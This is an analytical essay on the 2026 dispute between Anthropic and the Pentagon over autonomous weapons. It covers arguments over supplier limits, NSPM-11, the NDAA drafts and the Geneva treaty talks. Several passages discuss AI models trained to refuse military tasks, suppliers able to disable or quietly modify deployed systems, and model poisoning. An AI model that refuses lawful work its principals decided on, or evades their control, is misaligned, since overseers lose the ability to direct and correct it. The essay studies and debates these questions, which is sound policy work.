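The general law of war still applies. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would currently do so little to limit civilian deaths that using them would probably break international law. If so, a contract for "any lawful purpose" arguably already excludes them, and Anthropic was risking its business for contract language it did not need.

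A contract that only requires lawful use may not rule out every autonomous weapon, since one that attacks warships on the open ocean may be lawful. More importantly, such a contract lets the buyer decide what is lawful. According to *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Opinio Juris, 2026), it is unresolved how distinction, precautions and proportionality apply to algorithmic targeting, so a supplier that objected would have to win a difficult legal argument, probably about classified facts. If the contract names the forbidden use, the supplier only has to show that the use occurred. The negotiations suggest that both sides understood this. The Pentagon told CBS that it accepted the two restrictions in principle, but Amodei said the wording it sent contained loopholes such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate".

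A gap in the law does not make a company the right body to fill it. Rosen writes that contracts are no substitute for proper governance. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Congress, not a company's terms of service, should define how AI may be used in war (*Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*). Amodei also told CBS that Congress needed to act and that arguments between a private company and the Pentagon were "not tenable" in the long term, but he said someone had to draw a line until Congress acted.

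Kent asked how Congress could catch up with a technology that keeps accelerating. Amodei answered, "I think there's only catching up once," because the issues are few. That is plausible for a rule about who must authorise an attack, which need not change with every model, but much less plausible for reliability standards. If Congress does nothing for ten years, limits that a company set as a stopgap will have become permanent.

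### The freedom not to sell

A simpler argument, which avoids most of these difficulties, is that Anthropic is a private business that may decline part of a job, and the government may hire someone else. "We can choose to sell or not sell whatever we want," Amodei told CBS, adding that "there are other providers". This argument doesn't require Anthropic to have special wisdom about war.

The government has some power to override a company's freedom to refuse. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. If the government does not carry out this threat, the argument from that freedom is strong, because few people believe that a company must build whatever the state requests. But the argument would protect a company that refused out of spite as well as one that refused out of conscience, and it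 gives no reason to think that a particular limit is wise.

The argument also depends on Anthropic being replaceable, and Amodei's statements on this are in tension. In the same interview, he cited military officers who said losing Claude would set them back by six to twelve months or longer. A refusal with that much effect on the armed forces is more than an ordinary commercial choice. Anthropic has since come to look easier to replace. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left the company by September. This makes the refusal easier to justify, since it did not leave the country without AI, but it also means the refusal prevented less.

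### Soldiers can refuse and machines may not

The conscience argument would hold even if the models made no mistakes. Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026) quotes a New York Times interview in which Amodei said that constitutional protections within the military depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". An autonomous drone swarm might operate without any human who could refuse such an order.

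Amodei had set out his reasoning at more length a month earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He observes that even dictators need people to carry out their orders, and that people have limits to how cruel they are willing to be. Autonomous weapons reduce the number of people a ruler needs. His main fear is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He applies this to democracies as well, because a government could turn such an army on its own citizens.

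Even if soldiers rarely refuse orders, a leader planning something unlawful has to consider whether the troops will go along, and may drop the plan because of that doubt. A recent dispute in the United States shows how seriously leaders take this possibility. In November 2025 a group of Democratic politicians released a video reminding troops of their duty to disobey illegal orders. Salon reports that the Justice Department tried and failed to indict them, and that Hegseth tried to demote one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy pilot, but a judge intervened.

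Greater reliability makes this problem worse, since a perfectly reliable weapon would carry out every unlawful order it was given. Anthropic has not always raised both concerns. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, issued on 27 February, gives unreliability as the only reason for the weapons exception. If that were the only reason, the exception should end once the models improve. The conscience argument would keep it in place until something could replace the soldier's refusal. Amodei's essay suggests oversight that is "more direct and immediate", perhaps involving branches of government other than the executive. No company can create that oversight, so Anthropic can only withhold its product in the meantime.

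Anthropic's contract term addresses this fear only loosely. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) says that keeping a human in the kill chain answers the concern "partly". If one officer approves every strike by ten thousand drones, a human is in the chain, but that officer has replaced thousands of soldiers who might each have refused. A limit designed to address this fear would require a minimum number of people in the kill chain, or approval from separate chains of command.

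An alternative would be to train the machines to refuse. Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and national security at King's College London, told Salon that future models might be able to weigh whether an act is legal, though perhaps not whether it is moral. At present, the supplier decides what a model refuses. The D.C. Circuit included such trained refusals in what it counted as manipulation when it upheld the designation of Anthropic. They would also give the company a much larger role in military decisions than its contract did.

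### Objections to the company as gatekeeper

DoD spokesman Sean Parnell summed up the democratic objection when he wrote that the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. Anthropic can also change its rules without asking anyone. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, recorded a new version of the company's general usage policy from 12 November 2026, with new provisions on weapons development.

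Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that no private company should take part in operational decisions and that his two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". That distinction holds, because a supplier that refuses to power a type of weapon is not directing a military operation. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, supports the company's stand while agreeing that elected governments should make the strategic decisions about war. Moreover, no legislature had voted for the "any lawful use" clause, which came from a memorandum by Hegseth. He is unelected, although he answers to a president and the Senate confirmed him.

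Still, a ban on a whole category narrows what commanders can plan, and the democratic objection would become serious if all the leading companies adopted the same ban, because they could then deny an elected government a type of weapon without any public decision. In his essay, Amodei himself lists AI companies among the actors that people should worry about, and says that they lack the legitimacy of a state. The objection therefore supports a limited role for suppliers. They may withhold their own product openly, on stated grounds, as long as the government can look elsewhere and the legislature can overrule them.

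Critics have also questioned the company's motives. The Decoder mentions accusations that Anthropic stokes fear to limit competition, while others point to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir. The newsletter Nonzero accepts that Amodei's stand was sincere but adds that it had public relations value, especially among Anthropic's own staff. In the same week, the company abandoned the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels without adequate safety measures. Its chief scientist said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

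That last fact is the most damaging, because the same reasoning would apply to autonomous weapons as soon as a rival sold them. But the refusal put Anthropic's $200 million contract at risk, and the company later told a court that it might lose far more. It is less clear how much Amodei expected to lose, since he told CBS on the day of the designation that its impact would be "fairly small". Mixed motives do not make a claim about reliability false, and outsiders can test the claim. Motives matter more when the company asks people to trust knowledge that only it has. Anthropic has since published a prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, and Overton (2026), in *Anthropic's prospectus*, reads it as revealing the limits of AI safeguards and of human oversight. Shareholders may also be less willing than the founders to accept limits that cost money.

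The remaining complaint is that the line is arbitrary. A Small Wars Journal article calls Anthropic's position "a selective ethics". Nonzero points out that Anthropic asked what part Claude had played in the attack on Venezuela but did not object to it, and that Amodei had raised no concern about a possible war with Iran. US forces later used Claude in that war for work that included "target identification", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. When asked whether the company's tools had played a role in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei said he did not know.

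The line is sensible if it rests on his conscience argument, because a person who receives a proposed target can still say no and answer for the decision afterwards. His product-safety argument doesn't justify the line, because a model that is too unreliable to select a target alone may also be too unreliable to propose one to a tired analyst who approves nearly everything. A supplier that cannot find out how its model was used also cannot know whether that analyst was a real check. If Anthropic takes its own warning about reliability seriously, it has reason to set conditions on decision support too, such as a minimum time for human review or a record of how often reviewers reject the model's suggestions.

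## The case for leaving the decision to the government and the armed forces

The officials who reject supplier limits argue that public institutions already set limits on autonomous weapons and that a contractor has no standing to add more. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in February that the government's current safeguards should be enough, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

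### Who answers for a strike

If an American strike kills the wrong people, a military court can try the commander, Congress can question the Secretary of War, and voters can turn against the president's party. Voters have no comparable power over the head of an AI company. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, wants these decisions to stay "in the hands of the people" and says that anyone who wants defence companies to go beyond what elected leaders require is asking for a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks what standard should determine which uses are allowed, if not the laws of an elected Congress. Luckey sells autonomous weapons to the Pentagon and would gain if suppliers stopped objecting to them, but Thompson, who reaches the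 same view, has no such interest.

Another argument for letting the armed forces alone decide is that it makes responsibility clearer after a disaster. When a company shares control of a weapon with a commander, the commander can say that the software refused a legitimate order, and the company can say that the commander should not have relied on the software.

Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who defended Anthropic, replies that a free society lets people decline work they object to. He is right, but this only protects a company's right to stay out, and Luckey's complaint is mostly about companies that sell to the military and then want a say in what it does. Wiblin (2026) also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to support unrestricted use. A poll does not bind an elected government, but this one makes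 it harder to argue that suppliers are imposing limits on an unwilling public.

### Whether "lawful" is enough of a limit

The law of war binds a commander whether or not a software contract mentions it. If Congress banned a type of autonomous weapon, the ban would also apply under every contract with an "any lawful use" clause, without renegotiation. A supplier's own list of prohibited uses does not change automatically with the law, so it could still forbid a use that legislators had debated and approved.

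No American statute deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so critics object that "lawful" means little. The government has a good answer to half of this objection. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack, so it is unlawful to use a weapon in a crowded town if it cannot meet them there. Where Congress has not legislated, American practice leaves military policy to the president and the department, within their existing powers, and not to contractors.

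The other half of the objection still holds, because the department that wants to use the weapon also interprets the law. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assess the policy that followed the dispute. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, concludes that it is still unsettled whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set the limits. He thinks Congress should set them, and wants it to write the revised rules on weapons autonomy into law.

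His advice matters because officials can easily set aside rules that are not in statute. In a Department of War (2026) memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements" that slow the adoption of AI. Hegseth did not name Directive 3000.09, but it is internal policy and his wording seems broad enough to cover it. A government that justifies its control by citing existing law therefore has reason to want more of its policy written into statute.

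### Exceptions, and who interprets them

Michael's practical complaint was that he could not run a military on a list of exceptions. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the department's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of terms in Anthropic's contract, including a ban on using the model to plan missile or bomb strikes. He spent three months putting scenarios to the company. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where the soldiers are asleep, and only a laser under AI control can react in time. By his account, Anthropic granted an exception for that case and was open to others, but he could not know every exception that "a three-million-person department" would need. In *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, an Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek, he also says he could not predict every use over the next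 20 years.

The problem grows with the number of suppliers. Luckey described a "patchwork" in which planners would have to check one operation against five companies' rules, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). He also does not think better drafting would help. If a company allows autonomy only for defence, somebody has to decide whether a weapon is defensive when it protects a ship taking part in an attack, or a carrier group stationed off the coast of a country that considers its presence aggression.

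These are the government's best practical arguments, though they are stronger against 25 pages of terms than against the two exceptions Anthropic was defending by February. Under "any lawful use", military lawyers still have to settle difficult definitions, such as who is a civilian and how much harm is excessive. But they can do so quickly, and they know the classified facts and the rest of the operation, which a company's lawyers usually don't.

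### Ninety seconds to respond

Michael's most quoted scenario involves Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence programme, which would put weapons in space. Defenders might have 90 seconds to respond to a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound. Software would have to tell the warhead from decoys and choose an interceptor, and Michael doubts that a human operator could even make out the target. He considers autonomy low-risk here "because it's in space" and because the weapon only attacks something that is attacking it.

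The two sides disagree about how Anthropic responded to this. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives a defence official's version of a similar exchange about a nuclear missile. The official said Amodei answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. An article in Small Wars Journal dates that agreement to negotiations in December 2025. Michael told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

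A safeguard that required a phone call during a missile attack would be absurd, but even Michael says the company was willing to make some exception for missile defence. The scenario therefore doesn't show that the company's ban would have left the country undefended. It is also unclear why missile defence needs a general-purpose model. The Phalanx gun already shoots at incoming missiles without one. Interceptors in space would need far better software than the gun has, but telling a warhead from a decoy is a narrow recognition task.

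The case for dropping human approval holds only when there is too little time for it and a mistake would have tolerable consequences. A senior defence official told the Post that Pentagon policy keeps a human in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons, although such a decision may also have to come within minutes. The Pentagon accepts the delay because a mistake would be catastrophic. An interceptor in empty space meets both conditions. A laser over an airbase comes close if friendly aircraft stay away. A swarm that hunts for vehicles in a town fails the second condition, even if its attack is just as fast.

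### Rivals, and the risk of moving slowly

Michael expects China to build armed swarms and autonomous underwater vehicles whatever American companies decide. If it does, an American company's refusal to take part would not keep such weapons out of war, and it might leave American troops to face them with slower weapons. Thompson accepts this too, and he wants elected leaders rather than a company's executive to decide how the United States responds.

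Hegseth's January memorandum turned the same worry into a general rule: under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", or AI that does not fully behave as intended. He ordered arrangements for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He also told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

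A serious argument for the rule is that delay causes casualties that nobody traces to the official responsible, so bureaucracies tend to consider the risks of a new tool and ignore the harm of going without it. A unit that waits two years for a perfect drone detector may lose soldiers whom an imperfect one would have saved.

But Hegseth offered no evidence for the comparison and applied it to everything from office chatbots for three million people to software for "kill chain execution". The comparison is plausible for a chatbot, because a clerk can correct its mistakes. For a weapon that selects its own targets, the answer depends on how often it fails and whom it hits, and 30 days after a model's public release is little time to learn either. Michael was more careful, saying that the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. Under that approach,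 the military could approve a missile interceptor before it approves a drone swarm over a town.

The outlet Inkstick is a little unfair when it complains that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", though not for a measure of error.

The race with China is also a reason to keep good suppliers. Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, asks what the United States gains by giving up the talent and technology of a leading AI company. In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, participants counted America's private innovators as an advantage over China, but warned against assuming that a lead in technology automatically becomes a military one.

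### Dependence on one supplier

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified settings. Michael said he saw the risk in this after Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's part in the capture of Maduro. He recalled wondering whether troops in the next fight would be left at risk if "this software went down, some guardrail picked up". He took the problem to Hegseth, and it became a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. Anthropic says its question was routine.

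A military has reason to worry about such dependence even if it trusts the company. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe several ways a supplier can narrow a state's choices without meaning harm. The supplier may update the model to refuse more requests. The possibility that it will withdraw gives it leverage in negotiations. Over time, staff may come to treat one product's limits as the normal limits of the work. Wei and Shu want the state to keep control over which version of the model runs, when it refuses, what records it leaves and who gives final approval. Their test for any system is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or left.

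They propose making models replaceable and placing the state's own software between a model's output and any action. They describe a design but report no experiments, so how well it would work in combat is unknown. Michael drew a similar conclusion about suppliers, saying he wanted "all of them" because "I need redundancy". In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

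Redundancy, however, weakens the case against any one company's limits, because a refusal by one company matters little to the military if several other models can take over the task. Michael also wanted every company on "the same exact terms". Identical terms would be convenient, since staff could switch models without checking whose rules apply, but the military doesn't need them to protect itself from being cut off. He feared that a rogue developer might "poison the model", but that could happen even at a company that had accepted every clause, and the defence against it is testing.

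### What NSPM-11 orders

President Trump made much of this case into policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. They must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company is able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether a company with approval could shut a system down or only modify it. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, suggests that it could do either.

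This is hard to fault as a rule against remote shutdown. No army should go into battle with software that a company can turn off from its office, and the rule still allows a careful supplier to hand over a model and openly explain what the model will not do. It is less clear whether a trained refusal counts as a capability to "prevent use". If officials know about the refusal and accept it, nothing changes without their knowledge. But the D.C. Circuit later read similarly broad words in the 2018 Act to cover refusals, and officials could read this rule the same way. Hegseth's January memorandum is clearer on this point. It calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and Lawfare interprets this as covering the guardrails inside a model as well as the contract.

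NSPM-11 also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. This applies to their work as subcontractors too. An agency may make exceptions of up to one year, such as for a current operation or for testing, but its head must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

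The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the targets as AI companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". The memorandum itself is narrower, because a single refusal would not amount to the repeated pattern it describes, and its policy section never mentions "any lawful use". A company that openly declined one category of work, and could not interfere with software it had delivered, could fairly argue that the memorandum did not apply to it. However, it would have to make that argument to the officials who wanted it removed, and the memorandum gives it no right that it could enforce in court.

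The fact sheet presents accountability as a central pillar and traces authority from voters, through the president they elect, down to the soldier. The operative sentence in the White House memorandum, NSPM-11, covers less. It states that commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, civil liberties and privacy, but does not mention civilians or friendly troops whom a weapon hits by mistake. Military law and Directive 3000.09 already cover such cases, so NSPM-11 adds little to accountability for autonomous weapons beyond ordering an update of the directive.

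Horowitz reads the accountability language more generously, as making commanders responsible for the appropriate use of AI, and sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. But he doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out, because such a framework works only if those who enforce it respect institutional checks. A later order gives some support to his doubt. On 20 November, according to Crowell & Moring, Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold communications that the administration considers privileged. Congress can still question officials, but it will find it harder to learn from a supplier how a system performed.

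### The missile maker

Supporters of the Pentagon ask why an AI company should have more say than a missile maker, which does not choose the targets. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* criticizes both sides, but grants that tanks, artillery pieces and hand grenades do not come with ethical guardrails and that the Pentagon may reasonably demand products that meet its needs.

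The analogy holds for individual strikes. The company that builds a missile does not know when the army will fire it or at whom, lacks the military intelligence needed to judge that decision, and is not accountable for it. The same is true when the weapon uses AI. Amodei agrees that the department makes military decisions, and says that Anthropic never objected to a particular operation.

Missiles do come with operating limits, as Boeing's aircraft do. A typical missile, for example, will not arm until it is a safe distance from the launcher. But the buyer usually specifies or approves such limits, so they are a precedent for limits that both sides agree on, and give little support to a supplier that insists on its own.

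The analogy between AI companies and missile makers is weakest for autonomous weapons. A person chooses a missile's target, but an autonomous weapon's software selects its own, and the company that trained the software has influenced which shapes and patterns it will treat as a tank. The company still should not decide who the enemy is, but it bears some responsibility for what its software misidentifies as the enemy, much more than a missile maker bears for where a soldier aims.

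The case for government control is also stronger because AI models keep changing, while a stored missile behaves the same from year to year. Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* points out that an AI company can tighten its rules overnight, and a model may then refuse a task it performed the day before. Hegseth's 30-day target leaves the military little time to test each update before installing it, so the department's own haste increases the dependence it complains about.

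Finally, the armed forces buy AI differently from missiles, which they usually order to their own specifications. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), they mostly buy AI as ordinary commercial software, under rules that start from the seller's standard terms, including its limits on use. The government can ask for wider rights, but the seller must agree and often asks for more money. If the Pentagon wants as much freedom with AI as it has with missiles, it can pay for those rights or commission its own model, which NSPM-11 allows when a commercial product does not meet its needs.

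### Choosing another supplier and punishing a refusal

The day before the February deadline, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that if Anthropic did not agree, the department would "terminate our partnership with Anthropic and deem them a supply chain risk" (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). Ending the partnership and deeming the company a supply chain risk need separate justifications.

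Hardly anyone disputes the government's right to walk away from a contract, and the arguments about accountability, exceptions and dependence all support it. Amodei called it the department's prerogative to choose contractors that share its vision, and promised to help with a smooth transition to another provider. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the Post that the solution was "to cancel the contract" and that going further was a different level of escalation.

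NSPM-11 stays mostly, but not entirely, within that right. It tells agencies to end contracts "for default or for convenience". Convenience means that the government no longer wants the work. Default means that the company has broken the contract, which can leave it paying for a replacement and hurt its chances of winning other contracts. A supplier that has kept to the limits in its contract has not defaulted, even if the government now finds those limits inconvenient.

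The supply chain risk designation, on which the two courts disagree, goes well beyond choosing another supplier, but it has a respectable security rationale. Claude can enter a military system as part of another contractor's software, so cancelling Anthropic's own contract might not end the military's dependence on Claude. That would justify keeping Claude out of those systems, but not Hegseth's original announcement that military contractors must cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, which Thompson thought went beyond the law and would have "decimated" the company.

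Thompson nevertheless explains why a government might want to go that far. Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if AI is that powerful, no state will let a private company build it and keep the final say over its use. By this argument, the government will destroy the company or remove its leader unless the company accepts a subordinate position.

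Thompson's argument may be right as a prediction, but Wiblin objects that Thompson goes from describing what powerful states tend to do to saying what people should accept. Wiblin also argues that the government's conduct does not fit the theory, because a government that feared private power on this scale would try to restrain the whole industry, probably through Congress. The government instead singled out the company that had warned it about the danger and signed contracts with that company's rivals.

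## The case for limits set by legislatures and treaties

Many people who disagree about Anthropic's refusal agree that Congress should have settled the question. Amodei and Vinh Nguyen both want Congress to legislate. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for such guardrails in the annual defence act.

The principle behind these requests is that nobody should be the judge in their own case. A company can drop its own limit when competition gets harder, as Google did, and an armed force interprets the rules on the weapons it wants. Legislators neither sell nor fire the weapons, they debate in public, and voters can remove them. Their laws can also bind both companies and armed forces.

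The weakness of this view is that legislators know less than the companies or the armed forces. They depend on classified Pentagon briefings and company lobbying, and a fixed error rate chosen in 2026 might make no sense by 2028. They are better placed to decide who answers for an attack, what records a weapon must keep and who tests it. The Senate's main proposal roughly follows that approach.

### The Senate committee's text

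The annual National Defense Authorization Act sets US military policy and authorises spending. It almost always passes, so members of Congress attach rules to it that might fail on their own. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act for fiscal 2026 already ordered the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the models it uses.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of its language on autonomy to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also took substantial parts from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen.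 Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The Republican majority accepted the language, and the committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). The vote is weak evidence of support for any one section because it covered a $1.14 trillion bill, but the rules did pass a committee that the president's party controls.

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09 and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Neither phrase is precise. The draft's list of required weapon features is more useful. Human operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end the attack, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The weapon must also give its controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data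 and logic behind its choice of targets.

These requirements mostly concern design, so a weapon that allows supervision may still fly with nobody watching it. It is also unclear what supervision would mean once jamming has cut a drone's radio link. A timer that makes the drone break off after ten minutes might count as a means of termination, but it would not let an operator stop the drone from attacking a bus it had mistaken for an armoured vehicle.

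The record-keeping rule could be more useful. If a drone hit that bus, investigators could check which label the software had given the bus, with what confidence, and whether an operator had seen the warning. They would have more trouble establishing the "logic", because an image-recognition network can log its score for "armoured vehicle", but the score does not show which features of the picture produced it.

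The draft would also write the Pentagon's existing review procedure for autonomous weapons into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that these weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Unless Congress rejects the Pentagon's budget request to cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the office would have to take on this added work with far fewer resources.

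Another provision creates a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they happen more often than disasters and teach lessons with less harm. If a targeting program locks onto an ambulance and an operator stops it, nobody dies, but other units with the same software may never hear of it unless there is a duty to report.

The draft's one outright ban forbids the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. Pentagon policy already keeps a human in that decision, so the ban would mainly stop a later administration from changing the policy quietly. It would not cover AI that selects targets for nuclear weapons, a use Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to prohibit in a separate bill. It apparently would not cover software that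 warns a president of an incoming attack either, even though a false warning could do as much harm as an automated launch.

The committee set conditions on other weapons but banned none of them. It urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and it proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. Its framework includes neither Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons nor the prohibition that Human Rights Watch seeks.

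### A stricter bill

Congress could write much tighter rules. On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would do so, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or attack targets. A human would have to set limits on each weapon's targets, area and time, and the weapon could not widen them without explicit human authorisation. Senior officials would review each weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

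Schiff's rule on lost communications is the most concrete in the bill. If an unmanned weapon's link fails or degrades, the weapon may attack only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. A drone could therefore complete its attack on a chosen tank after jamming began, but it could not search for another. The rule is clear, but it has a military drawback. An enemy with a good jammer could stop an American swarm from searching for new targets, while the enemy's own swarm might continue to do so.

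The bill would also make a "designated commander" accountable for every attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed to it. That would remove the excuse that the software chose the target. But the bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who could be a general far from the battle. A general cannot exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over thousands of separate attacks. The general would instead approve broad classes of attack in advance, and junior officers or the software would make the decisions about individual attacks.

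### The House version and the December bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk. The committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a draft from May, would require the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09. The new policies must include requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and "auditability", meaning that investigators can reconstruct what the system did. These subjects overlap heavily with the Senate's, but the House version would let the Pentagon set the requirements.

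The House's instruction went further in one respect, by also covering software that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling the extension to mission planning a "big change". That change would bring target-recommendation systems, including any that use models such as Claude, under the directive. A better act would combine the House's scope with the Senate's specific duties.

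The House draft would create a permanent programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through to operation, but it would also require a framework for deploying new AI models rapidly.

The Senate committee's bill went to the full U.S. Senate as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) on 15 June. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the act, as Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps a House plan for a register of test sites and for regional test hubs. Better test sites make realistic trials easier, but having them does not mean a weapon must pass one. Both chambers still had to pass the bill before Trump could sign it. The June drafts show what each committee wanted, but they are a poor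 guide to which duties will become law, because negotiators on the defence act often soften or drop provisions.

### The Red Cross proposal

An American statute would not restrain Russia's V2U or Israel's Harpy, so the ICRC has called since 2021 for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate the rest.

The first ban would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would add little to existing law, which already requires commanders to judge whether an attack is proportionate, because they cannot do so without predicting what a weapon will hit. The second would cover autonomous weapons that target people. This would require new law, because shooting an enemy soldier is generally legal. The ICRC's reasons for wanting it are partly practical, since software may not recognise a soldier who is surrendering, and partly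 ethical, like those of Human Rights Watch.

All other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A human would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time. The Phalanx gun would probably comply when a ship uses it at sea. A swarm sent to find vehicles in an inhabited town would break the limits because civilians are present, even if its image recognition were excellent.

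### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The main forum for negotiating a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto.

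The wording of the drafts shows how far apart the members are. In March 2026 the US delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Other delegations rejected this as too weak, with some reason, since an operator can act in good faith and still be unable to stop the weapon. In September the group agreed on 23 points as elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Løvold of Lex International, which favours a treaty, describes that text as heavily watered down.

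The member states then met in November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold recounts how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. "Protocol" became "an instrument". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

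The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only then whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The ambassador has a point, because the group's previous task was only to list possible elements. But either Russia or the United States can still block a binding result in 2028.

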